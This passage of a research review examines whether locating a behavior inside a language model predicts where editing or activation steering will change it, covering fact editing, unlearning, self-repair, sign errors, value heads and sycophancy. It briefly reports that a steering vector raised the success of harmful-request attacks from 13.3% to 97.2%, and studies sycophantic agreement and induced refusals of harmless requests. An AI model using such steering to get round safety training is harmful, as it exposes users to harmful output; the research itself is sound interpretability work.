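Sometimes the choice of layers barely affects the main result. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares ways of choosing which layers to edit in Gemma 3, using a method that trains a separate network to make the edits. Edits succeeded 94.8% of the time at the last three layers and 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing. Tracing helped more on a finer test of whether edits generalize, raising the score from 70.9 to 75.0. None of these studies repeats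 Hase and colleagues' fact-by-fact regression, and apparently no one has done so on a recent model.

### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Facts are a narrow kind of behavior, and ROME edits MLP blocks. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied something closer to value steering. They tried to make a model's answers more truthful by changing the outputs of attention heads. They first applied an earlier method, inference-time intervention, to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether an answer is true. They kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and steered each along the difference between its average outputs on true and false answers.

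These 16 heads initially seemed special when Wang and Veitch compared steering them with steering 16 random sets of 16 heads, scoring the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness. The chosen heads did clearly better, and the random ones often had no noticeable effect. Many researchers would accept this as evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness, and the comparison is a stronger test than most steering studies include.

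But the random heads may have failed because their steering vectors were poor, rather than because they were bad places to steer. To separate these possibilities, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edits on pairs of true and false answers to the same question, with an objective that makes the true answer more probable relative to the false one. Leaving out some details, the trained edit changes the residual stream at a layer by

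(a · o) × sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads h

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the stream. Training sets the vectors a and b_h. Each b_h works as a steering vector for one head, and a · o adjusts the steering strength at every token.

Training edits at the 16 chosen heads made the model about as truthful and informative as training the same kind of edit across all heads, but the random sets of 16 often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly picked heads, one head at a time. Five of these heads matched training across all heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

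The results for single heads may explain those for groups. If editing one head is enough for about a fifth of all heads, roughly 98% of random sets of 16 will contain at least one such head. The single-head results also fit the idea that an edit can override information from elsewhere. Every head writes to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can use that access whatever the head normally does.

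Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit alone gives little or no evidence that the edited site encodes the behavior. Agarwal and colleagues later report the same gap between localization and control for steering vectors.

The site sometimes matters. Nineteen of the 24 single heads did not match full training, and the 16 chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. More importantly, the choice of heads made a large difference with simple steering vectors, which most people use. The experiment also covers only one model and one behavior.

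Wang and Veitch suggest that simple vectors worked better at the chosen heads because the probes and the vectors came from the same true and false answers. A head with an accurate probe was therefore also likely to have a clean difference between its averages for true and false answers. A search on antonyms would not have this advantage, because it would use opposite words to choose the site and statements about values to build the vector. A layer that handles opposites well might not separate fair statements from unfair ones.

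### When the location affects how deep a change goes

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the information behind the old one. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested whether this depends on which parts of the model are edited. They confirmed that causal tracing is a poor guide, since fine-tuning only the parts it identified often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, but they found that another way of choosing parts did help.

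Guo and colleagues' main task was to change which sport a model associates with certain athletes, in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They trained probes to read the athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and picked the MLP blocks where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which is where the model seems to look up the sport. They then fine-tuned only those blocks, and compared the results with those from fine-tuning about as many parameters at sites chosen by tracing.

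When the researchers asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, edits to the lookup blocks produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits at the traced sites. They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes to see whether the models would recover the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits at the traced sites, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. Editing the lookup blocks had only a small advantage in a second task, which reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf.

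Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to what each search measures. Tracing scores a part by its effect on the output, which favors parts that extract the answer and put it into the required form. Changing those parts leaves the original information in place, so the model can still retrieve it when the format changes. The antonym search also scored heads by their effect on the output, so it may have favored heads that help produce a one-word answer.

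All of these studies have to infer where a model keeps its information, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) set the location themselves. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, such as email addresses. The people were divided into groups, and training on each group's details could change only a randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights assigned to that group. They then applied existing methods for making models forget and checked which weights those methods changed.

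In the smaller model, the best existing method suppressed the email addresses almost as well as a method that was given their true location, but it targeted the right weights barely better than chance. It scored 0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect targeting, while the method given the location scored 0.915. Because the researchers knew the true location, this is the most direct evidence that a successful edit does not confirm that the localization was right.

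Knowing the true location was still useful. When Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details, fewer of the forgotten email addresses resurfaced under the method that had targeted the right weights. For phone and driver's license numbers, the best existing method prevented this equally well. The two methods used different training objectives, so the location may not explain the whole difference for email addresses. Ordinary training doesn't confine facts to a fixed set of weights, so most models may have no such precise location to find.

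A steering vector doesn't change the model's weights or erase anything, so for steering fairness, resistance to retraining matters less than the multiple-choice result. Steering at a site that makes a model's hiring stories fairer might have no effect when the same model ranks a list of applicants, and a researcher who tests only stories would miss this.

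## Why can a site that matters fail to change the behavior?

Most of the evidence from factual recall is about changing a model's weights. Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test on activation steering and reached much the same conclusion as Hase and colleagues. Agarwal's team located one kind of mistake in five models and tried to reverse it, but steering almost never worked in one of them, Phi-4.

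### One wrong sign in a long calculation

When Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix (a single number computed from the matrix's entries), it answered 323 instead of 83. The method alternately adds and subtracts four terms, and the model wrote a minus before the third term instead of a plus. The rest of its arithmetic was correct.

Agarwal and colleagues collected errors like this from determinants and from integration by parts, a calculus method in which minus signs are also easy to lose. They added correct solutions for comparison, which brought the total to 3,253 cases. They used 1,000 to choose layers and set up the tests, and held back the other 2,253 for testing.

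1. Replay the model's own solution up to the token just before the sign.
2. After each layer, convert the residual stream directly into scores for plus and minus, as if the model had to answer at that point. The lead is the score of the sign the model wrote minus the score of the other sign, in logits. The layer with the largest lead is where the decision peaks.
3. Measure how much each layer's MLP block adds directly to the lead, and choose late layers that add a lot.
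4. Subtract a "sign direction" from the output of two of those MLP blocks.

The sign direction d comes from the weights that turn the model's final vector into token scores. It is the weights for "−" minus the weights for "+", adjusted for the model's final rescaling step and set to length 1. With h for an MLP block's output, the intervention replaces h with

h − α(h · d)d

A dose of α = 1 removes everything the block writes along the sign direction. A dose of 3 goes past zero and pushes twice as far toward plus.

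The table shows the share of errors whose decision peaked in the last quarter of the layers, and the share of wrongly written minus signs that a dose of 3 flipped. The depth figures leave out errors in which the written sign led by less than 2 logits at the end.

| Model | Peak in last quarter, determinants | Peak in last quarter, integration | Flipped, determinants | Flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
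| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 70% | 39% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 97% | 100% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 97% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 100% | 28% | 37% |

These flip rates combine both batches. On the held-back cases alone, they range from 4% to 93%, although the 93% is 13 of 14 cases. Over all models and tasks, the sign direction flipped 294 of 923 cases, while a random direction of the same size flipped one. The effect therefore depends on which direction is used, and it fails in Phi-4.

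Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the held-back cases, and 23 of the 29 scored predictions passed. One of these was that Phi-4 would barely respond, but they made it after working with a first batch of Phi-4's errors, so it doesn't show that they could have predicted the weak response from the depth of the decision alone. Four of the six failures came from Gemma. According to the appendix, the layers chosen on Gemma's first batch were not the strongest on the second, but the main text names a different pair of layers as fixed in advance, so Gemma's figures deserve some caution.

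### Several layers can write the same signal

A site that matters can be only one of several that do the same job. In Qwen, Agarwal and colleagues identified five layers that push toward the wrong sign on determinants. Removing the sign direction from any one of them lowered the wrong sign's lead by at most 0.46 logits. Removing it from all five lowered the lead by 2.52, compared with an average of 0.42 for random sets of five layers. The five separate effects add up to at most 2.3, slightly less than the effect of removing the direction from all five layers together.

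Steering showed the same pattern. Subtracting the direction at one Qwen layer at a time, at doses up to 2, flipped at most one of 143 errors. Subtracting it at two layers together, at a dose of 3, flipped 11 of the 39 errors in which the model had written a minus. The higher dose probably accounts for part of the difference. Still, a researcher who tried only the top-ranked layer could easily conclude that the search had failed, when the intervention had covered too few layers.

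### Other parts can make up for the change

In self-repair, other parts of the model change their output in response to an intervention, whereas redundant layers contribute whether or not anyone intervenes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's top answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

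Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 logits to the right token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing a head even raised the score. Possibly 30% of the repair came from normalization, the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

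Both studies removed something from the model, and a model that makes up for a missing head won't necessarily counteract an added vector, though there is some evidence that it does. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines answers in which steering pushed a model off topic and the model then corrected itself. Internal features associated with self-correction were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary answers, and 2.1 times as active after the correction. The self-correction reduced the effect of steering but didn't eliminate it.

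Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) give a more general explanation in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They found that later layers tend to move artificial activations back toward "basins", the regions that activations from real text occupy. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from compliant answers lay in separate basins. Pushing the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

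If this account is right, later layers will partly undo a small push that stays within one basin, while a slightly larger push can change the behavior abruptly. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering a model from English to Chinese, giving each activation the strength needed to move it into the Chinese basin. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones. A site that seems unresponsive may therefore only need a different steering strength.

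### Some parts push the other way

Parts of the same layer can work against each other, so an intervention that weakens all of them can lose part of its effect. In layer 60 of Gemma, on integration by parts, removing one attention head lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 logits, while removing another raised it by 0.51. When Agarwal and colleagues removed all the identified heads that supported the wrong sign, its lead fell by 0.80. When they also removed the opposing head, the lead fell by only 0.41, about half as much.

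Neighboring layers often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the next layer's contribution pointed partly in the opposite direction, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exactly opposite and 0 unrelated). They suggest that this is why steering often needs large vectors. But they didn't find this pattern in the Phi models, so it can't explain Phi-4's resistance. It was also absent in GPT-2, the family that Niranjan and colleagues say they steered toward fairness.

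Layers also differ in how their output depends on what the model is about to write. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish fixed layers, which push toward minus whichever sign the model favors, from amplifying layers, which support the sign it already favors. Qwen's layer 75 is a fixed layer, and it pushed toward minus by an average of 1.02 logits even in correct solutions where the model wrote a plus. The model still wrote the plus because layer 77 pushed strongly toward it. Llama's layer 79 is an amplifying layer, and it added 3.38 logits to the plus in the same kind of case.

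The paper concludes that fixed layers respond to subtraction and amplifying layers resist it, but its results don't support this rule. Llama has the clearest amplifying layer but was one of the easiest models to steer, while Qwen, the clearest case of fixed layers, had lower flip rates than every model except Phi-4.

Activation patching can miss layers where steering works. Qwen's two fixed layers have much the same output in correct and incorrect solutions, so copying that output from one kind of solution to the other changes little. When Agarwal and colleagues copied the average output from wrong solutions into 141 correct ones at either layer, no answer changed. A search by patching would have ranked these layers near the bottom, even though subtracting the sign direction there flipped more than a quarter of the wrong minus signs.

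A layer's role can also change with the task. Gemma's layer 58 pushed toward minus on determinant errors, even when the model wrote a plus, but on integration errors it supported whichever sign the model wrote. Some of the heads Wang tested changed roles similarly between rule tasks and antonyms.

### A push can be too small for the margin

Steering rarely corrected Phi-4's signs, even though it shifted the model's logits strongly. On determinants, a dose of 3 lowered the wrong sign's lead by an average of 8.8 logits in Phi-4, more than in any other model, and by 0.7 in Mistral. Yet steering flipped 3% of Phi-4's wrong minus signs and 34% of Mistral's.

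Phi-4 differed mainly in its margin, the wrong sign's lead over the right one before steering. In the first batch of determinant errors, Phi-4's median margin was 17.8 logits. The medians for Gemma, Llama and Qwen were roughly 5.5 to 7.5, and Mistral's was lower. In Phi-4, a dose of 3 left the wrong sign with about 58% of its original lead. At the median, that is about 10 logits, which makes the wrong sign roughly 30,000 times as probable as the right one. The only two errors that flipped in this batch had margins of 3.5 and 3.75.

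Much larger doses did flip some errors. At a dose of 12, subtracting the direction at one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and at another layer it flipped 29 of 40 integration errors. But on integration, the average push at that dose was larger than the largest margin in the batch, so this was closer to overpowering the model than to correcting it. Agarwal and colleagues also set a separate dose for each error, based on its response to smaller doses, but this flipped only 5 of 10 determinant errors and 2 of 6 integration errors.

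In Phi-4, more layers also contribute to the error. On determinants, about 15 MLP blocks add to the wrong sign's lead, and the two that Agarwal and colleagues steered supply only 19% of the MLP blocks' total contribution. Replacing the outputs of the top 15 with their averages lowered the lead by just 1.34 logits. This probably understates the blocks' effect. Nearly nine in ten of Phi-4's errors were wrong minus signs, so if the averages came from similar cases, they would have contained much of the same push toward minus.

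A large margin doesn't always prevent steering from changing an answer. Ten of Qwen's integration errors had a median margin of 17.3, about the same as Phi-4's on determinants, and steering flipped three of them. But a large margin can hide the effect of steering from a test that counts only changed answers. Steering changed almost no answers in Phi-4, though it removed about 40% of the margin. Similarly, a fairness vector could considerably shift a model's preference between two job applicants without changing which one it chooses. Measuring the preference in logits would show whether the site is unresponsive or the steering is too weak.

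### The vector removed minus signs, right or wrong

Agarwal and colleagues found that when steering did flip wrong minus signs, the same vector at the same strength also damaged correct solutions. The table shows the share of signs that flipped on determinants.

| Model | Wrong minus | Correct minus | Correct plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
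| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

In the four models that responded to steering, it was more likely to flip a correct minus sign than a wrong one. In Llama it flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of the 72 correct plus signs. The vector evidently represented that a sign was a minus, not that it was wrong. Llama solved about 81% of the determinant problems without steering, so using this vector on every problem would probably introduce far more errors than it corrected.

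Agarwal and colleagues built the vector by subtracting the weights for one of the tokens "−" and "+" from the weights for the other. Those weights contain no information about whether a minus is correct in a particular calculation, so their difference can't give a direction for correctness. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether such a direction exists. More accurate localization wouldn't have helped, because the vector would still have lacked that information.

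A fairness vector can fail in the same way. Suppose a model often passes over better-qualified women, and a vector makes it more likely to hire the woman in any story. The vector will correct many unfair decisions, but it will also make the model reject men who were the better candidates. Testing it only on stories in which the model had been unfair to a woman would make it look like a success. A table like the one above would need stories in which the woman is clearly better qualified and stories in which the man is, including ones where the model already chooses well.

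Building the vector from fair and unfair decisions, instead of from single words, could help, but only if the examples are balanced. Among the sign errors, wrong minus signs outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one, so the average difference between wrong and correct solutions could partly reflect the sign itself. Similarly, if the fair decision in most examples is to hire the woman, the vector will partly be a vector for hiring women.

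### Was Phi-4 really well localized?

The last quarter of the layers is a coarse location, covering ten layers in Phi-4 and twenty in Llama. We would also expect almost any decision about the next token to appear there, because the method reads every layer with weights that the model itself uses only at the end. On 48 simple subtraction problems, four of the five models answered every problem correctly and peaked in the last quarter every time. All ten combinations of model and task scored between 70% and 100% on this measure, so it had little chance of predicting the differences in steering.

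A finer analysis might have predicted Phi-4's resistance, although Agarwal and colleagues write that the size of the margin and the number of layers involved can be measured only by intervening. The margin is the gap between two output scores in an ordinary run, and their own layer-by-layer measurements already showed that Phi-4's push toward the wrong sign was unusually spread out across layers.

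A more serious problem is that the layers identified in Phi-4 did poorly on a causal test. Removing the sign direction from five of them lowered the lead by 0.19 logits on the held-back determinant errors, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by an average of 2.70. The identified layers appeared to write the sign, but the sign did not depend on them in particular. The Phi-4 result is therefore strong evidence that we can't tell where steering will work from where a decision becomes readable, but weaker evidence against activation patching, which measures the effect of changing a part of the model.

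The study also doesn't test whether other layers would have been better places to steer. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the sign direction at two layers near the middle of each model, with almost no effect. But the amount they subtracted depended on how much each layer wrote along that direction. The middle layers presumably wrote little, so the subtraction there was small. A vector of fixed length might have worked at those layers.

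The domain is also narrow, since each case involves one token in a replayed solution. The steered models' full solutions were too long and too often incomplete to score in large numbers. Fairness could be harder to steer because it involves many tokens, or easier because a choice between two similar applicants has a small margin. We can't tell which from the sign errors, but they show that localization can fail to predict steering even when the behavior is a single token with a known right answer.

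### Does steering recreate a natural activation?

A steering vector can also work without reproducing anything the model normally computes at that site. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) begin with an edit that does change a quantity the model uses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down its current state after each one. Then they altered the model's internal representation of one part of the state, leaving the written text unchanged.

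In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time. Random edits of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. When Shih and colleagues swapped in a different next move, the model's answer changed to match. The edit had therefore changed the state the model was computing from, rather than simply pushing the model toward a particular answer.

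They then tested function vectors on converting verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating words from English to Spanish in a Llama model. They started with prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activations at the chosen layer and every later one with those from a prompt with correct examples. The table shows how much of the reference effect other interventions achieved when applied only at the chosen layer.

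| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The natural difference is the distance between the activations that the correct and shuffled prompts produce at that layer. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so steering did not work by restoring the activation the model would normally have had there.

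One likely reason is that the chosen layers, blocks 7 and 8, come early. If most of the function-vector heads are in later layers, as in GPT-J, the natural activation there doesn't yet contain much information about the task. Later layers can also attend to the shuffled examples again and overwrite what a single patch supplied. The results therefore don't rule out that steering recreates a natural state in later layers. But when Shih and colleagues added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not turned it into a lasting task state by then.

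The direction also mattered more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, four other directions of the same length produced at most 8.5% of the reference effect. In Qwen, three comparison directions, including another task's function vector, produced 61% to 67%, more than the task's own function vector. A random direction produced only 17.5%, so a random-direction control like the one in the sign study would have made the Qwen vector look more specific than it was. A stricter control for a fairness vector would be a vector of the same length built for an unrelated behavior.

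## Where in a language model are social values expressed?

Most of the evidence on sites and steering comes from word tasks, facts and arithmetic. Fewer studies have looked for sites using values, but they let us compare those sites with the ones found using antonyms. These studies measure quite different things as "values".

Some studies use Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a psychological theory that sorts people's motives into ten values: achievement, benevolence, conformity, hedonism, power, security, self-direction, stimulation, tradition and universalism (concern for all people). The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, next to each other and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides. To measure a model's values, researchers ask it how well short descriptions fit it, or have it choose between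 actions that serve different values.

Other studies use preference data, pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. In these data, the "harmless" answer is the preferred one, even if both were harmful. A third group measures conduct, such as relying on stereotypes or agreeing with a user's mistake. Conduct is the closest to fairness in a hiring story, because a model can give answers that support equal treatment on a questionnaire and still favor one applicant.

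### Heads that distinguish good answers from bad ones

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for "value heads" in six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. They covered harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, and three qualities of writing (coherence, complexity and verbosity). For each one, they gave the model questions followed by good or bad answers, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a probe on that output to tell good answers from bad ones. The value heads are those with the most accurate probes.

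In Qwen3-8B, under 3% of the probes on heads were more than 80% accurate for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. In all six models, the heads with the most accurate probes for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness were mostly in the middle layers.

A probe can accurately read a value from a head's output even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, Ma and colleagues masked the top 15% of heads for each value, reducing their output to a thousandth of its normal strength. For comparison, they also masked five random sets of heads of the same size. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that another language model judged to have each quality.

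| Quality | No masking | Random heads masked | Value heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the first four qualities depend on small sets of heads, but complexity and verbosity don't. The other models mostly fit this pattern. However, in Llama-3.2-3B and Yi-1.5-9B, masking the harmlessness heads did not lower harmlessness significantly more than masking random heads. In both Qwen models, masking the verbosity heads reduced verbosity more than random masking, but only by 3 to 4 points.

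Ma and colleagues don't report choosing the random heads from the same layers as the value heads, so part of the difference in their effects could come from masking so many heads in the middle of the model. Masking might also damage the text in general, which would make answers seem less honest and less helpful. To rule this out, they measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. In four models, perplexity was identical to two decimal places with no masking, with value heads masked and with random heads masked. This is implausible because masking random heads lowered honesty by about 20 points in one of these models. The masking probably had no effect in the perplexity test, perhaps because of a software error. If so, we don't know whether value heads also matter for ordinary language.

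The choice of heads can also depend on small decisions about the data. Ma and colleagues had labeled an answer incoherent if people rated its coherence 0 or 1 out of 4. When they applied the label only to answers rated 0, the new ranking of heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of only 0.13 with the old one. Masking the new top heads left coherence at 0.85, slightly above normal. The ranking of helpfulness heads was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two labelings.

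Steering the value heads had far smaller effects than masking them. To steer each head, Ma and colleagues added the average difference between its outputs on good and bad answers. This raised honesty from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B, while harmlessness in Qwen3-8B went from 0.58 to 0.57. The masking results therefore show that these heads matter for honest answers, but not that steering them is a good way to make answers more honest. Ma and colleagues did not report steering random heads for comparison.

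### Values with and without an instruction

A model can express a value because of its training or because its instructions tell it to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether these two cases use the same directions in the residual stream, mainly in two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had each model answer 26,334 questions from real chatbot conversations twice, first with no special instructions and then with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to prioritize one of Schwartz's ten values.

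Another model labeled which answers expressed the value. Han and colleagues then built two vectors per value from the average difference in activations between answers that expressed it and answers that didn't. The intrinsic vector came from answers given without instructions, and the prompted vector came from answers given with instructions. They added each vector at different layers and measured the effect with the values questionnaire. Both kinds worked best in the middle layers.

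In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, intrinsic vectors raised scores on the six-point English questionnaire by an average of 1.86 points, and prompted vectors raised them by 2.44. Han and colleagues then removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other. For an intrinsic vector a and a prompted vector b, the remainder of a is

a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b

The remainder of the intrinsic vectors raised questionnaire scores by only 0.23, while the remainder of the prompted vectors still raised them by 1.31. This suggests that prompted vectors contain something extra that helps steering. But when the model answered in its own words and a judge scored the answers out of 10, the two remainders added about the same amount, 0.57 and 0.52. The extra part may therefore help more with the questionnaire format than with expressing values.

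Some of the difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors is unrelated to values. This difference was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Han and colleagues steered along the average difference while giving the model harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged it to comply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of these attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2% on one set of requests. A fairness vector built by instructing a model to be fair could likewise make the model more obedient in general, and a test that measures only fairness would miss this.

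Han and colleagues also traced the vectors to neurons in MLP blocks. They grouped the neurons by whether each writes mainly along the direction the two vectors share or along the direction in which they differ. Amplifying the first group often increased value expression the most. But they did not rank attention heads, so we can't compare these neurons with value heads or with the heads found on the antonym task.

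The examples used to build a vector matter as much as the instructions. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o for texts about the value "security" and found that many concerned digital or financial security. Of the 25 most frequent context words in those texts, 22 were not among the most frequent words in the contrasting texts. A vector built from this material would partly represent computers and money. Jin and colleagues instead had GPT-4o rewrite each positive example to express the opposite value in the same situation. After this change, the two sets shared 17 of the 25 words.

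At each layer, they trained a classifier on these pairs and used its direction as the value vector v, scaled to length 1. They then added the smallest push that made the classifier confident that the value was present:

push = (s − w · e − b) / |w|

Here e is the current activation, w and b are the classifier's weights and bias, |w| is the length of w, and s is the classifier score for the chosen confidence level. The model adds the push times v only if the classifier's confidence is below that level and a separate detector finds that the prompt is related to the value.

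Jin and colleagues steered at every layer where the classifier was more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering made the text less fluent. Steering several layers worked consistently better than steering one. The method controlled the ten values more successfully than prompting, fine-tuning or the averaging method of Panickssery and colleagues. But because it steers many layers at once, its success doesn't show that a value has one best site.

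### Understanding a value and acting on it

Schwartz's ten values don't include fairness as a separate value, but Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, used a different list that includes equality, one of the values that Niranjan and colleagues steered. They trained probes on the outputs of the MLP blocks in six models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, using only abstract descriptions of each value. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers. They also detected the values in stories and in reasoning about decisions.

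Steering along the probes' directions changed how the models judged concrete events and which actions they chose, but not how they judged abstract descriptions of the values. If this holds generally, how a model handles a value word such as "equality" could be largely separate from how that value affects its decisions. That would weaken the case for using antonyms, since an antonym task tests only how the model handles words.

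A simpler possible explanation is that a description of equality is so obviously about equality that steering has little room to change the model's judgment. Zhang and colleagues excluded events and decisions where the model was already nearly certain, but they describe no such restriction for the abstract descriptions.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy is easier to locate than fairness because researchers can use questions with known answers. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. They compared three prompts:

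- The plain prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model correctly answers D.
- The opinion prompt adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to B.
- The swapped prompt contains no opinion but exchanges the labels B and D, so that B is now correct and the model answers B.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered prompts, but the change is sycophantic only in the opinion prompt. Chen and colleagues patched each head's output from the plain prompt into the two altered ones. A head that matters in both helps produce whichever answer the model gives, while one that matters only in the opinion prompt probably carries information about the opinion.

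In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, mostly the same heads mattered from layer 17 onward whether or not the user had stated an opinion. The correlation between their effects in the two cases was 0.85. Chen and colleagues call the strongest of these answer retrieval heads. In layers 0 to 16, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads had a strong effect only when the user had stated an opinion. On questions where the opinion had changed the model's answer, patching the four strongest of these opinion heads lowered the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

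Without the swapped prompt, the search would have ranked both kinds of head as important for sycophancy. Steering the answer retrieval heads could then easily have changed the model's answers in general. Removing the opinion heads is safer, since removing any one of them lowered accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6 percentage points.

The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B. After ten opinion heads were patched, 18.6% of Mistral's answers and 23.0% of Gemma's were still sycophantic. Removing the best single head raised accuracy when the prompt contained a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points in Llama, but by no more than 18 in the other two models.

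Chen and colleagues also tested whether a search on one form of sycophancy finds the heads for another. In Llama, eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same when the questions had no answer options, when the user gave the opinion in a later message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?". Some of the heads that mattered in that case seem to suppress the model's original answer instead of carrying a new one.

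### The model's own route and the steering route

The parts of a model that carry a steering vector's effect may also differ from those that produce the behavior without steering. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tested this for refusing harmful requests and for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each behavior, they took a known steering vector and looked for two circuits: the earlier connections that give the activation its component along the vector, and the later connections that carry the vector's effect to the output.

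For refusal, both circuits were small: 699 of 260,956 connections recovered 98.8% of the component. In a separate test, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu removed a larger set of 3,000 connections, and the model's preference for refusing collapsed. Restoring only the component along the refusal vector recovered 94% of the loss. Refusal is therefore a favorable case for steering, because the vector corresponds closely to something the model uses.

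The results for sycophancy were more mixed. Steering the whole model with a vector built from its responses lowered the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. Steering through a circuit of about 3,000 connections lowered it almost as far, to 39.4. But a circuit of 14,656 earlier connections recovered only 77% of the component along the same vector, and that component accounted for less than a third of the difference in behavior between instructions to be sycophantic and instructions not to be. Steering can therefore work through a small circuit even when the behavior itself depends on much more of the model.

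The effect also varied with the token positions steered. A sycophancy vector applied to the prompt at layer 15 closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior. Another vector, applied at layer 20 while the model wrote its response, closed 21.0%, and using both closed 74.9%. The two vectors differed in direction and layer as well as position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position. But it does show that a layer number alone doesn't fully specify where to steer a value.

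### What tuning on preferences changes

Developers usually train a base model further so that it follows instructions and gives answers people prefer. If this training changed only a few layers, those layers would be natural candidates for steering values.

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, using 80 pairs of answers. In each pair, people had preferred one answer and rejected the other. Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time and measured how much this increased the base model's preference for the answer people preferred. The effect was largest in the middle, around layer 8.

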